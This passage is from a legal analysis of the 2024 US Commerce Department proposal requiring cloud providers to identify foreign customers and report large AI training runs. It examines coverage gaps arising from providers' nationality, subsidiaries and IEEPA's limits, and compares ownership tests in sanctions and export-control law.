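| Foreign | Foreign reseller of a US cloud | Abroad | Yes, by the reseller: § 7.302(c), § 7.303(b) | Yes, through the US cloud: § 7.308(a)(2), (b) |
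| Foreign | Non-US provider | US | Only if the provider is "located in the United States": § 7.301, § 7.302(a) | Only if the provider is "located in the United States": § 7.301, § 7.308(a)(1) |
| Foreign | Non-US provider | Abroad | No: § 7.302(a) | No: § 7.308(a) |

The rules do not cover American developers, whichever provider they use and wherever the data centre is. For foreign developers, the location of the data centre makes a clear difference only when the provider is non-US.

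In the reseller rows, when an American developer rents from the Lisbon firm, the American cloud company still has to identify the Lisbon firm, which is its foreign customer. It would learn the Lisbon firm's name and owners but not the American developer's name, because the Lisbon firm can stop checking once it has established that its customer is American.

### Why extending the rule to non-US providers would not be enough

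A provider had duties towards a developer only if the provider was a US IaaS provider, or a foreign reseller supplied by one, and the developer or one of its beneficial owners was a foreign person. The lease between the Delaware company and the Norwegian provider meets neither condition.

If BIS had rewritten the rule to cover every cloud provider in the world, and Norway had agreed to enforce it, the Norwegian company would meet the condition about providers. It would ask the Delaware company who owned it, find two American founders, and have nothing to report to Washington. But if a French developer rented the cluster next door to train a model of the same size, the Norwegian company would have to report that run.

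If the duties had been extended to American customers without changing the provider definition, American cloud companies would have identified American developers and reported their training runs in Virginia, but the Norwegian lease would still have gone unreported. The change might even have made matters worse by giving American developers a reason to move to foreign clouds. Under the proposal as BIS wrote it, they had almost nothing to gain by moving, since the duties didn't cover them at home.

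BSA warned that identity checks before an account opened would make non-US providers more attractive. The warning is more convincing about foreign customers, who faced the full checks on an American cloud and none on a Norwegian one. An American customer had less reason to move, because on an American cloud it mostly just had to prove that it was American.

Covering the Norwegian lease would therefore have meant changing both conditions. Requiring training reports for it would also have meant rewriting section 7.308(b), which limits those reports to foreign persons' transactions.

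### A non-US provider with a site in the United States

If the Norwegian company also ran a data centre in Virginia, directly rather than through an American subsidiary, the machines there would be a US IaaS product because they would operate on US territory. But only a US person can be a US IaaS provider, and a company organised under Norwegian law could qualify only as a "person located in the United States". The proposal defines "person" to include companies but does not define "located".

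Covering the Norwegian company makes sense because its servers in Virginia would be as useful to foreign attackers as an American company's.

But a literal reading would go too far. The definition applies to a whole person, not a single site, so the Norwegian company would also become a US IaaS provider for its clusters in Norway. The definition would apply to customers too, so a foreign developer with a small office in California could claim to be a US person, and its provider would no longer have to report its training runs. The provider would probably still have to identify the people who controlled the developer if they lived abroad. BIS is very unlikely to have wanted either result, and it could have avoided both by counting only the part of a foreign company that is in the United States.

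An American developer renting the Norwegian company's machines in Virginia would be outside the rule on either reading.

### An American cloud that resells foreign-owned machines abroad

An American cloud company might lease machines in Norway from the Norwegian company and rent them to a developer in Brazil. The American company is a US IaaS provider because the definition covers a US person that offers "any" IaaS product. Because the machines are in Norway, they are a US IaaS product only if a US person owns the product.

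The answer depends on whether the "product" is the hardware, which the Norwegian company owns, or the service the Brazilian developer buys, which the American company arguably owns. A brief remark in the preamble gives the second reading some support, though not much. The Bureau of Industry and Security said there that it "considers Reseller Accounts as IaaS products", and the American company holds such an account with its Norwegian supplier.

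Whether the Norwegian hardware is a US product matters because the two main sections apply to different groups. Section 7.302, on identification, applies to each "U.S. IaaS provider of U.S. IaaS products". Section 7.308, on training reports, applies to "each U.S. IaaS provider". If the hardware is not a US product, the American company does not need to run an identification program for the Brazilian developer but still has to report the developer's training run. The report must include the developer's name, address and payment details, which section 7.302 would not have required the company to collect.

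The difference in wording may be an oversight by BIS. At the start of the preamble it used "U.S. IaaS providers" as shorthand for US providers of US products, and it later said the rule would affect "all U.S. providers of U.S. IaaS products". But the difference also matches the two executive orders. BIS said the provisions carrying out Order 13984 would apply to US providers offering US products. For the provisions on foreign resellers under Order 14110, it mentioned only US providers. Order 14110 also called for the training reports. The American company would probably have had to report the run, because section 7.308 has no product limit. It is more doubtful that the company would also have had to identify the customer.

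### An American developer working for a foreign client

An American developer could also come under the proposal as a provider. If the Delaware company rents an American cloud to train a model for a Brazilian client, the exclusion in section 7.302(d) takes the account out of the rule because the cloud's customer is American. But the training is "for" a foreign person, which section 7.308 covers. In BIS's example of training in somebody else's building, the American company doing the work had to report. The Delaware company might therefore have to report its run for the Brazilian client, even if it used the Norwegian company's cluster.

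BIS did not make clear whether such a company is an IaaS provider. The duty would apply only to work for a foreign client, so it would not cover a Delaware company training a model for itself in Norway.

### An American developer with a foreign shareholder

Suppose the Delaware company sells exactly 25 percent of its shares to a French citizen who lives in Paris. She is a beneficial owner, because the test is "at least 25 percent", and she is not a US person, so the company can no longer use the exclusion on an American cloud. If she moved to New York, she would become a US person, and the company could use the exclusion again.

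A foreign investor who owned 24 percent of an American developer would not count unless she had "substantial control" over the company. Four such investors could together own 96 percent without any of them meeting the ownership test. The proposal also gives no method for counting shares that an individual holds through a fund.

If a foreign shareholder owns 25 percent of an American developer, the American cloud company must collect and verify her name, address and other details. The developer is still a US person, so it is not a "foreign customer". The list of minimum information applies to foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, so on a strict reading the provider needs it only for the shareholder.

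It is harder to say whether the provider must report the developer's training runs. Section 7.308(b) covers a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person, and a developer that trains a model for its own business is not obviously acting on behalf of a minority shareholder. But the report must name "the foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner of the customer", which would make little sense if a foreign owner could never trigger a report. It still seems more likely that the provider need not report, because paragraph (b) defines what is reportable and the naming requirement only covers what goes into a report. A cautious provider might well have reported anyway.

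If this developer used the Norwegian provider instead, nobody would have to identify its French shareholder, although the customer's nationality would no longer be an obstacle to doing so. Extending identification to non-US providers would therefore have covered an American developer with a large foreign shareholder, but not its wholly American competitor in the same data centre.

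## Branches, subsidiaries and parent companies

The 2024 cloud proposal treated an American company's foreign branch as American and its foreign subsidiary as foreign, even if the two shared an office and staff. A branch is part of the company that opened it, so when a Delaware company's Oslo branch signs a lease, the Delaware company is the tenant and owes the rent. A subsidiary in Oslo would be a separate company, formed under Norwegian law, with the Delaware company as its shareholder. It would sign the lease in its own name, and its parent would not ordinarily owe its debts.

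BIS's definition of a US person follows this distinction, since it covers an American company's foreign branches and does not mention its foreign subsidiaries. The Oslo subsidiary is therefore a foreign person, even if Americans own all of it. By the same logic, a Delaware company is a US person even if a parent in Brazil owns all its shares.

### What commenters asked for and what BIS wrote

When Commerce asked in 2021 how to define "United States person", the commenters who answered wanted the definition to exclude foreign subsidiaries of American providers. They argued that including these subsidiaries would go beyond Order 13984, which they read as addressing threats from US IaaS products, not from products that foreign subsidiaries offer.

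That argument is weaker than it sounds. Trump's order defined a US IaaS product partly by who owns it, so servers in Norway that belong to an American parent are US products even when its subsidiary rents them out. The commenters had a better argument in the order's definition of a US person, which covers foreign branches but not foreign subsidiaries.

In the preamble to its proposed regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that an American provider's foreign subsidiary "is not considered to be" a US infrastructure-as-a-service provider itself. The proposed definitions do not include this point.

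Law firms reported BIS's position on subsidiaries differently. In JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024), Kelley Drye wrote that Commerce "has clarified" that foreign subsidiaries would not be covered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) said more cautiously that BIS "may later clarify" this. BIS had already stated its position, but in a preamble, which is not regulatory text, so Morrison Foerster's caution is understandable. Kelley Drye's summary is too broad because BIS wrote only that a subsidiary is not a US *provider*. The subsidiary could still be a foreign reseller or customer, and the proposal had rules for both.

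### An American cloud that sells through a Norwegian subsidiary

Suppose an American cloud company forms a Norwegian subsidiary, and a French developer rents 100,000 chips from that subsidiary to train a reportable model.

If the subsidiary bought the chips, runs the data centre and signs the contract, it is a non-US provider, just like an independent Norwegian company. Neither the subsidiary nor its American parent has to identify the French developer or report the training run.

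If the parent runs the cluster and the subsidiary buys capacity from it to resell, the subsidiary is probably a foreign reseller. BIS defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an IaaS account set up to supply third parties. An account is "a formal business relationship" for providing IaaS in which the details of transactions are recorded. A supply agreement between parent and subsidiary fits that description, and neither definition makes an exception for companies in the same group. The parent would therefore have to make sure its subsidiary identified customers and pass the subsidiary's training reports to Commerce. If the subsidiary neglected its program and did not fix it, the parent would have to stop supplying it.

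The question matters because large American clouds often sell abroad through local companies. Amazon Web Services, for example, contracts with most of its European customers through a company in Luxembourg. If such companies were neither providers nor resellers, the proposal would have missed a large share of the foreign customers it was meant to cover. BIS did not discuss this, but it is unlikely to have intended that result.

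A cloud company could still have avoided the rules by transferring the chips to the subsidiary and letting it run them, because there would then be no resale. BIS's definition of "transaction" mentions arrangements designed to evade the special-measures rules in section 7.307, but not arrangements designed to evade the other rules.

The answer is less clear if the subsidiary owns the chips but the parent's staff and software run the service. One could argue that the parent is "offering" the service. But BIS defined a customer as whoever "contracts with" a provider, which suggests that the French developer is the customer of whichever company it signed a contract with.

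### An American developer whose Irish subsidiary signs the contract

The Delaware developer from the earlier examples, with its two American founders, now forms an Irish subsidiary and has it rent a cluster from an American cloud. It might do this for tax reasons or because it already employs people in Dublin.

If two Americans own a Delaware company and its Irish subsidiary signs a contract with a US cloud provider to train an AI model, the customer is the subsidiary. The subsidiary is not a US person, so the US-person exclusion does not apply. The provider must verify the subsidiary's identity and, if it knows about the training, report the run as a transaction by a foreign person. This is true even if all the engineers are in California and the finished model goes straight to the Delaware parent. If the parent had signed the contract directly or through an Irish branch, the provider would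 have had nothing to report.

A foreign company has to name its beneficial owners whatever their nationality, so the provider's file on this customer would also have listed both American founders. It could have omitted the Delaware parent, the AI company they run, because BIS defined a beneficial owner as an individual.

An American developer could avoid being reported by signing the cloud contract in its own name, because the proposal covered only foreign customers. If its Irish subsidiary rented from an independent Norwegian provider, nobody would have to report the training run either, because the rule would not apply to the provider.

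### A foreign developer that buys through a Delaware subsidiary

A Brazilian developer might form a Delaware subsidiary to rent a cluster in Virginia from an American cloud. The customer is then a US person, so whether the exclusion applies depends on its beneficial owners.

If two founders in São Paulo each own half of the Brazilian parent, each presumably controls at least 25 percent of the Delaware company through it. They are foreign beneficial owners, so the provider has to identify them.

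But the parent might be a listed company with no large shareholder, or belong to a foreign state. Neither a company nor a state can be a beneficial owner under BIS's definition. The provider would have to ask whether any individual had "substantial control", a term BIS had not defined, over the Delaware subsidiary. If the subsidiary's only director was an American in Boston, the provider might conclude that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. The proposal would then no longer apply to the account.

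BIS could have argued that the Delaware company is hardly the real user if the engineers log in from São Paulo and the parent receives the model. One version of the exclusion covers only an account opened "for use by that U.S. person", and the training reports extend to transactions "for, or on behalf of a foreign person". But the other version of the exclusion doesn't include the "for use by" wording, and a provider that relied on it would have had some support in the text.

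This gap is more serious than the Irish one because the Delaware structure could have hidden the kind of foreign developer that Biden's order was about. The Irish structure would only have led to an unnecessary report to Commerce about an American company.

### One cluster, four sets of contracts

Take a single cluster in Norway that an American cloud owns, and a single team of engineers in California who work for the Delaware developer:

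- The Delaware developer rents directly from the American cloud. Nobody reports the training run.
- Its Irish subsidiary rents from the American cloud. The cloud has to report the run.
- The American cloud transfers the cluster to its Norwegian subsidiary, which rents it to the Irish subsidiary. Nobody has to report.
- The American cloud keeps the cluster, and its Norwegian subsidiary resells the capacity to the Irish subsidiary. The Norwegian subsidiary has to report to its parent, which has to report to Commerce.

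The chips and engineers are the same in each case. Forming a company takes a few days and costs little, but moving a cluster worth billions of dollars between companies would have tax consequences.

One argument for a test this formal is that a provider can look up where a company is incorporated in a public register within minutes, and any two providers will get the same answer. BIS also relies on separate incorporation in a much more established programme, the Entity List, which names foreign companies that exporters generally may not supply without a licence. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) explains that, under the "legally distinct" standard, the restrictions apply to the listed company and its branches but not to its separately incorporated subsidiaries.

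### Tests that look past incorporation

Other American rules do take ownership into account. Some cover the foreign subsidiaries of American parent companies, and others depend on who owns the customer.

The Cuba sanctions are the oldest of the rules that cover foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The Treasury's regulations, which date from 1963, bind any company, wherever organised, that Americans own or control, and set no minimum ownership percentage. A Norwegian subsidiary of an American cloud company must therefore comply with the embargo itself.

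The Iran sanctions did not originally cover foreign subsidiaries that acted independently of their American parents, and some American groups did business with Iran through them. Congress ended that in 2012. The regulations now cover a foreign company if a US person holds at least 50 percent of it by vote or value, holds a majority of its board seats, or otherwise controls its actions, policies or personnel decisions. If the subsidiary breaks the rules, the American parent pays the civil penalty.

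The Treasury's outbound-investment rule, in effect since January 2025, restricts American investment in certain Chinese technology companies, including AI developers. Under the rule, a foreign company is a "controlled foreign entity" if a US person holds more than 50 percent of its votes or of its board's voting power, or is its general partner, its managing member or, for a fund, its investment adviser. The American parent must take "all reasonable steps" to stop the entity from making a prohibited investment. A joint venture in which an American company held exactly half would meet the Iran test but might not meet this one.

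Chip export controls, by contrast, take a company's parent into account. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or certain other countries. An exporter therefore needs a licence to send these chips to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Ireland.

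In September 2025, BIS also published an ownership test for the Entity List, known as the affiliates rule or 50 percent rule. It extends a listed company's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50 percent. In an example from National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026), two listed companies' stakes of 30 and 20 percent are added together to reach the threshold. The test counts ownership, not control, so a listed company that held 40 percent and ran the board would not by itself trigger it. The rule excludes American companies.

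The affiliates rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025 under a truce, and China suspended export restrictions on rare earths in return, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without changing the rule, so it will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Until then the "legally distinct" standard applies, as Blank Rome (2025) noted when the suspension began.

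None of these tests determines who must identify cloud customers or report training runs. The table shows how each would classify the three subsidiaries if BIS had adopted it, with the chip-control and affiliates tests modified to cover American or Brazilian parents.

| Test | US cloud's Norwegian subsidiary | US developer's Irish subsidiary | Brazilian developer's Delaware subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
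| 2024 cloud proposal: place of incorporation | Foreign | Foreign | American, but loses the exclusion if a beneficial owner is foreign |
| Cuba sanctions: owned or controlled by Americans | American | American | American |
| Iran sanctions: at least 50 percent, a board majority, or control | Foreign, but its US parent is liable | Foreign, but its US parent is liable | American |
| Outbound-investment rule: more than 50 percent of votes, or an equivalent role | Foreign, but its US parent must police it | Foreign, but its US parent must police it | American |
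| Chip controls: headquarters or ultimate parent | American | American | Brazilian |
| Affiliates rule (suspended): at least 50 percent ownership | American | American | American |

Only the headquarters test classifies all three companies by who actually runs them. The Cuba, Iran and outbound-investment tests were designed to identify American parents, so they do not need to account for who controls a Delaware company. The affiliates rule exempts American companies, so it would miss the Brazilian developer.

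### What each test requires companies to find out

The rules that extend from an American parent to its subsidiaries are fairly easy to apply, because the parent knows which companies it owns. Doubt arises mainly over joint ventures and minority stakes that carry some power over management. The Cuba test is the vaguest because it sets no ownership percentage. Under the Iran rule, the government also has to show that the subsidiary knew, or had reason to know, that it was dealing with Iran. Under the outbound-investment rule, the parent would want records of the steps it took, such as training, internal controls and the use of its voting rights.

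A seller that has to identify its customer's parent company depends on what the customer is willing to disclose. Greenberg Traurig advised chip exporters to identify a customer's parent and headquarters before shipping. Since January 2026, exporters seeking certain chip licences have also had to list remote users with an ultimate parent in any of eight places, including China and Russia, according to the Federal Register (2026). The November 2026 remote-access rule goes further by requiring exporters to obtain evidence of "direct or indirect ownership or control" among a data centre's customers. Holland & Knight read this as broadening the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership.

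The affiliates rule would be the most demanding. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) quotes BIS as saying that exporters have an "affirmative duty to determine the ownership" of the other parties to a deal. An exporter that knew a listed company had a stake in one of them, but could not find out how large the stake was, would have to apply for a licence and explain how it had tried to find out. Liability would be strict, so an exporter could break the rule without knowing who owned its customer. Crowell & Moring think the duty to resolve ownership questions continues during the suspension. That is doubtful, because they rely on a warning sign that the suspended rule introduced.

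The cloud proposal also covered a customer's owners, but only those who were individuals. Requiring the name and headquarters of the customer's ultimate parent company would have been a small addition, and it would have revealed the Brazilian developer that owned the Delaware company.

### The objection from foreign governments

Foreign governments have long objected when the United States regulates companies incorporated in their territory. They argue mainly that a company has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, whoever owns its shares. The International Court of Justice relied on that traditional rule in the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, although the case concerned which state could bring a claim on a company's behalf, not sanctions.

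National courts have acted on the objection. In 1965 the American government told the Fruehauf Corporation to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China. French courts put a temporary administrator in charge of the subsidiary so that it could deliver them. In 1982 Ronald Reagan extended export controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A Dutch court ordered one of them, Sensor Nederland, to fulfil its contract anyway, and Reagan lifted the controls that November. Canada and the European Union later passed measures forbidding their companies, including those with American parents, to comply with the American embargo on Cuba.

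The United States replies that control is a real connection, because a parent that can direct its subsidiary could otherwise evade any law by incorporating the subsidiary abroad. Washington can also regulate the American parent for what it allows its subsidiaries to do, as it does with civil penalties under the Iran rules. The EU has moved some way towards this position. Since 2024 it has required European companies to use their best efforts to keep the foreign companies they own and control from undermining its sanctions on Russia.

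The objection is also weaker against reporting than against trade bans. Fruehauf's subsidiary and Sensor could not obey Washington without breaking a contract that their home courts would enforce. An American developer that had to report its Irish subsidiary's training run would be disclosing its own group's plans, and the subsidiary could continue its lease. Norway would have better grounds to complain if Washington required an American cloud's Norwegian subsidiary to hand over its customers' names and payment details, because the subsidiary would have to reconcile that demand with European data-protection law, which Norway applies.

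## Why the cloud proposal was written around foreign customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its treatment of American customers in three sentences under the heading "Prospective Customers From the United States". It wrote that Order 13984 addresses threats from foreign hackers and therefore calls for checks on foreign persons, so BIS was proposing checks on foreign persons. This explains what BIS did, since an agency carrying out a president's order has to follow it. It doesn't explain why Trump limited the checks to foreign persons in 2021, or why Biden kept that limit in 2023.

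Three possible explanations each account for part of the proposal's design. The two presidents may have been worried only about foreigners. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind both sets of cloud provisions, may not have let them cover Americans too. Or they may have thought that checking Americans would be unpopular, expensive or unnecessary.

### A threat from abroad

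The national emergency behind the cloud provisions concerns cyberattacks that start abroad or are directed by people abroad. In his report to Congress on the AI order, Biden tied only the sections on foreign cloud users and foreign resellers to that emergency.

The problem BIS described in its preamble is also entirely foreign. BIS said attackers hide behind short-lived servers and foreign resellers, which makes it harder for the government to find the victims and help them defend their networks.

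This explains why the government wanted to know about foreign customers. It explains less well why the government exempted Americans from verification, since a foreign hacker could most easily evade the checks by posing as an American. If the government had only wanted to catch foreign hackers, it might well have verified everyone, which commenters in 2021 generally supported.

The purpose also fits the hacking rules better than the training reports. An attacker who rents a server in Virginia gets American network addresses, which look less suspicious to American targets, so it makes sense to put the duty on American providers. A model that can help with cyberattacks is equally useful wherever it was trained, and as SIIA pointed out, a malicious foreign customer could move to a non-US provider. If the aim was to learn about dangerous foreign models, BIS would have wanted reports from Norwegian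 providers too. It left them out because American power over companies in other countries is limited.

### What Congress allowed the president to do

Congress passed the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (U.S. Code), or IEEPA, in 1977 to give presidents economic powers against foreign threats. Under section 1701, the president may use these powers only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat's source must be wholly or substantially outside the United States. The president may use the powers only against that threat, not "for any other purpose", and must make a new declaration to address a new threat.

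Under Section 1702, the president may investigate, regulate, compel or prohibit the use of property, and transactions involving it, if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in the property. Either the property or the person being regulated must also be subject to American jurisdiction.

A separate paragraph lets the President require "any person" to keep records and file reports about these transactions. This power is slightly wider than the power to regulate, because it also covers "any interest in foreign property" and any other information needed for enforcement.

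Congress also barred the president from regulating or prohibiting, even indirectly, personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format.

The lease in Virginia between the Delaware developer and an American cloud company probably fails the property condition, because one American company owns the machines, another rents them, and no foreign national has an obvious interest in the machines or the rent. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition was therefore probably right to doubt that IEEPA covers such deals. The government could perhaps point to foreign shareholders or lenders, but on that reading it could regulate almost every large American company under a statute about foreign property.

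Asking the Delaware company whether it is American is easier to justify, because IEEPA allows record-keeping needed to enforce a valid rule. So BIS could probably require providers to collect some information from Americans, but it could not easily have used IEEPA to demand reports on what Americans were training in Virginia.

### The American developer's lease in Norway

The Delaware developer's lease from the Norwegian company fits IEEPA better than its lease in Virginia. The Norwegian company owns the chips, so a foreign national has an interest in the property. The developer is an American company, so it is subject to American jurisdiction wherever it signs contracts. Under the text of section 1702 alone, the president could require the developer to report the lease.

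The Supreme Court has accepted similar uses of such powers. In *Regan v. Wald* (1984), it upheld Treasury regulations that stopped most Americans from paying for hotels and meals in Cuba. The Treasury had issued them under the Trading with the Enemy Act, from which Congress copied IEEPA's wording about foreign interests in property. An American renting a server from a Norwegian company is in much the same position as one renting a room from a Cuban hotel. (Congress has since exempted ordinary travel from IEEPA, but not computing.)

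A more recent precedent involves cloud companies. Under an order Biden signed in February 2024, the Justice Department restricts Americans' dealings in property with a foreign interest when the deal could expose large amounts of sensitive personal data. The restrictions bind the American party. According to Davis Polk's *DOJ finalizes rule restricting sensitive data transfers to countries of concern*, American companies must meet federal security requirements before they make a vendor agreement that gives certain foreign persons access to such data. Vendor agreements include cloud services, as the compliance-software company Tandem notes in *What the DOJ's New Security Rule Means for Financial Institutions*. An American insurer that stores its customers' health records with a Chinese cloud company may therefore have duties under IEEPA. The final rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive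 Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), adds due diligence and audit duties.

The comparison is limited because the two cases raise different concerns. In the insurer's case, the danger is that the foreign cloud company might hand the records to Beijing. The US government would want to know about the Norwegian company's lease because of what its American customer is training, and nobody is suggesting that the Norwegian company is a danger. Pillsbury's *DOJ Data Security Program Compliance Guide* lists six countries of concern (China, North Korea, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Venezuela), along with companies tied to them, and Norway is not one of the six.

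The threat condition is a much bigger obstacle than the property condition. The president must be dealing with a foreign threat, not just a foreign interest in the machines. If a foreign interest were enough, he could make every American who buys an imported product file a report. The current emergency is about cyberattacks, and a Delaware company training a model for its own business is not attacking anyone.

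The government's best reply is that foreign hackers might steal the model. The emergency Obama declared in 2015 covered the theft of trade secrets by computer, and the weights of an unreleased model are a valuable trade secret. If BIS required American developers to report large training runs on foreign machines and describe how they protected the weights, that would be a plausible way to deal with foreign theft. The 2024 cloud proposal asked about weight security for foreign customers' models.

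An opponent could answer that hackers can also steal weights from data centres in Virginia, so it makes little sense to single out leases from foreign companies unless foreign data centres are less secure. BIS would need evidence that they are. A court would also be more sceptical if the form included questions about the model's abilities or the developer's safety tests, which have little to do with theft. To oversee AI development more generally, the president would need to declare a new emergency and explain how American companies' training runs pose a threat with a foreign source. Judges rarely question such declarations, but in the recent tariff litigation the Court of International Trade found that some tariffs failed to "deal with" the emergency Trump had declared. The Supreme Court did not decide that point.

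The developer could also argue that it alone owns its code, data and weights, so there is no foreign interest in them. IEEPA lets the president demand "complete information relative to" a transaction, but it is debatable whether information about a lease includes what the tenant does with the machines. The size and dates of the lease clearly count. The number of training operations probably does too, because it measures how the developer used the Norwegian company's property. The case for including test results for the finished model is weaker.

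### Whether a model is informational material

The developer sends code and data to Norway and brings back a model. If these count as informational materials, the president cannot regulate their movement under IEEPA. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) concludes that it is legally uncertain whether the exemptions cover sending model weights abroad.

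In 2020 Commerce used IEEPA to try to stop American companies from providing hosting and other services to TikTok. Two federal courts blocked the restrictions, partly because they would have indirectly regulated the videos and other material that users shared across borders, which the exemption protects.

Reporting is a milder measure because a developer that has to tell BIS about a lease can still send anything it likes to Norway and back. Congress also barred the president only from regulating or prohibiting informational materials, and it put the reporting power in a separate paragraph. The developer could still object that the threat of penalties for a faulty report regulates those materials indirectly, but this argument seems weak if BIS asks about chips and dates and not about the model's contents.

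The exemption doesn't explain why BIS treated Americans and foreigners differently. A Brazilian developer that trains on an American cloud sends data in and takes a model out, just as an American developer leasing computing power in Norway does. If the exemption ruled out reports on the American developer, it would also have ruled out the reports BIS proposed on foreign customers.

### What the tariff ruling means for cloud rules

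In February 2026, the Supreme Court limited IEEPA in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, but the decision does fairly little to weaken a reporting rule. Six justices held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts read "regulate" in its ordinary sense, to control something or subject it to rules, and reasoned that taxing is a different power, which Congress grants explicitly when it wants to.

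A duty to identify customers or report a lease raises no revenue. IEEPA also expressly lets the president require records and reports, but does not mention tariffs. A fee on large training runs abroad, however, would probably be unlawful under IEEPA after this ruling.

One passage in the ruling helps the case for covering American developers. Roberts described IEEPA's powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and an American company renting computers from a Norwegian one fits the second description. But this was a remark in a case about tariffs, and the Court expressly declined to set the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

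Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an executive that claims a sweeping power must show that Congress clearly granted it. He rejected an exception for emergencies. Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him on this, so it is not a holding of the Court. Requiring a short report on each big foreign lease would be a modest use of IEEPA, so the doctrine is unlikely to be a problem. It could be a serious one if a president used foreign leases as the basis for licensing AI development in general.

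The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs, and Brett Kavanaugh argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. They might be less willing to uphold a rule that was really aimed at American developers.

### Privacy

Providers already know a lot about their American customers, but a legal duty to verify them would have affected a great many people with no connection to the problem. Someone in Ohio renting a small server for a personal website would have had to prove their identity, and investigators could have obtained the records. BIS showed some concern about this when it asked about deleting Americans' data.

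Still, it is hard to show that privacy decided the matter. BIS didn't cite privacy as its reason for checking only foreigners, and the objections that commenters raised under American law don't depend much on nationality. SIIA objected under the Stored Communications Act and also argued that logging customers' internet addresses would amount to using a "pen register", a device for recording connections that generally requires a court order. The second argument seems weak, because the pen-register law has an exception for providers operating and protecting their own services. Both laws protect foreign customers as well as American ones, so if SIIA was right, the rule would have been unlawful for foreigners too.

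The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, protects Americans but gives little or no protection to foreigners outside the United States. Even so, it doesn't prevent the government from requiring companies to identify American customers. The Supreme Court upheld the record-keeping duties of the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974, and banks have identified their American customers ever since.

Restricting the checks to foreigners created a privacy problem. SIIA warned that the reports could undermine Europeans' confidence in how the United States handles their data, and could also undermine the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies transfer personal data from the EU to the United States. To EU officials, a rule that collected information on Europeans but not Americans would have looked like the kind of surveillance that led the EU's top court to strike down the previous agreement.

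The cyber emergency gives better evidence of a political preference for leaving Americans alone. Obama's 2015 order authorised sanctions against people of any nationality involved in serious cyberattacks from abroad. In June 2025 Trump limited the sanctions to foreign persons in *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). Mayer Brown (2025) read the change as a policy decision to reduce Americans' exposure. According to *Trump Guts Biden-Era Cyber Order, Ends Sanctions for Domestic Hackers* (Jackson, 2025), the aim was to prevent the sanctions from being used against political rivals at home.

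That amendment came more than four years after Order 13984, too late to influence it. But it shows that two presidents could choose differently whom to cover within the same emergency, and that a foreign threat doesn't by itself mean only foreigners can have duties.

### Competitiveness

Competitiveness is an odd explanation for a rule that burdened foreign customers most, because those were the customers the American cloud industry worried about losing. Some commenters warned Commerce in 2021 that the power to ban foreign accounts would send business to companies based abroad. SIIA repeated the warning in 2024 and complained that only American providers would carry the burden. If BIS had mainly wanted to protect market share, it would have had more reason to exempt a bank in Frankfurt than a start-up in Texas, because the bank is more likely to consider a European cloud.

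Competitiveness is better at explaining why BIS kept the rule narrow. Verifying only foreigners meant fewer checks, and leaving out American providers' foreign subsidiaries spared them a duty that their local rivals didn't have. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government adopt such checks for companies renting out AI computing power, but also warned that Washington would have to balance oversight against American influence and industry strength. The United States can monitor AI training through its cloud companies because they lead the market, so it would lose some of that visibility if the checks drove customers away.

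### The expectation that American developers would report

According to the Institute for Law & AI, Commerce was already requiring American developers to report under the Defense Production Act (DPA) when BIS published the cloud proposal on 29 January 2024.

The DPA plan is a good explanation for limiting the training reports to foreigners. It can't explain the same limit on customer identification, which Trump had written into Order 13984 nearly three years before Biden's AI order. Order 13984 targeted hackers, who, unlike AI developers, could not be expected to report themselves.

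Using IEEPA for foreign customers was also less controversial. The Institute for Law & AI noted that Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry groups had questioned Biden's use of the DPA, while his use of IEEPA had been considerably less disputed. Using IEEPA to collect reports on Americans would have given those critics something else to object to, and they would have had a strong case on the Virginia lease.

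### What the law required

BIS had little choice, because both presidents had told it to write rules about foreign persons, and it could not have used their orders to make providers report on Americans' training runs. It could decide some details, such as whether to treat American providers' foreign subsidiaries as providers.

The presidents had more freedom, but how much depended on who was renting computing power from whom, and where. They probably could not have used IEEPA to require reports on an American developer renting from an American company in Virginia, so they almost had to exclude such rentals unless they used another statute or went to Congress. They had no direct power over an independent Norwegian company running its own data centre in Norway. IEEPA would not have let them impose a customer-identification program on it, though they could have pressured it in other ways, such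 as by restricting its access to the chips it needs.

The law is less clear when the same American developer rents from an American cloud's site in Norway. The machines are American-owned, but they are abroad, perhaps in a building with a Norwegian landlord. A president could argue that their location makes them "foreign property" for record-keeping purposes, or that the landlord's interest is enough. Both arguments are weak, and Congress may have used "foreign property" to mean property owned by foreigners rather than property located abroad.

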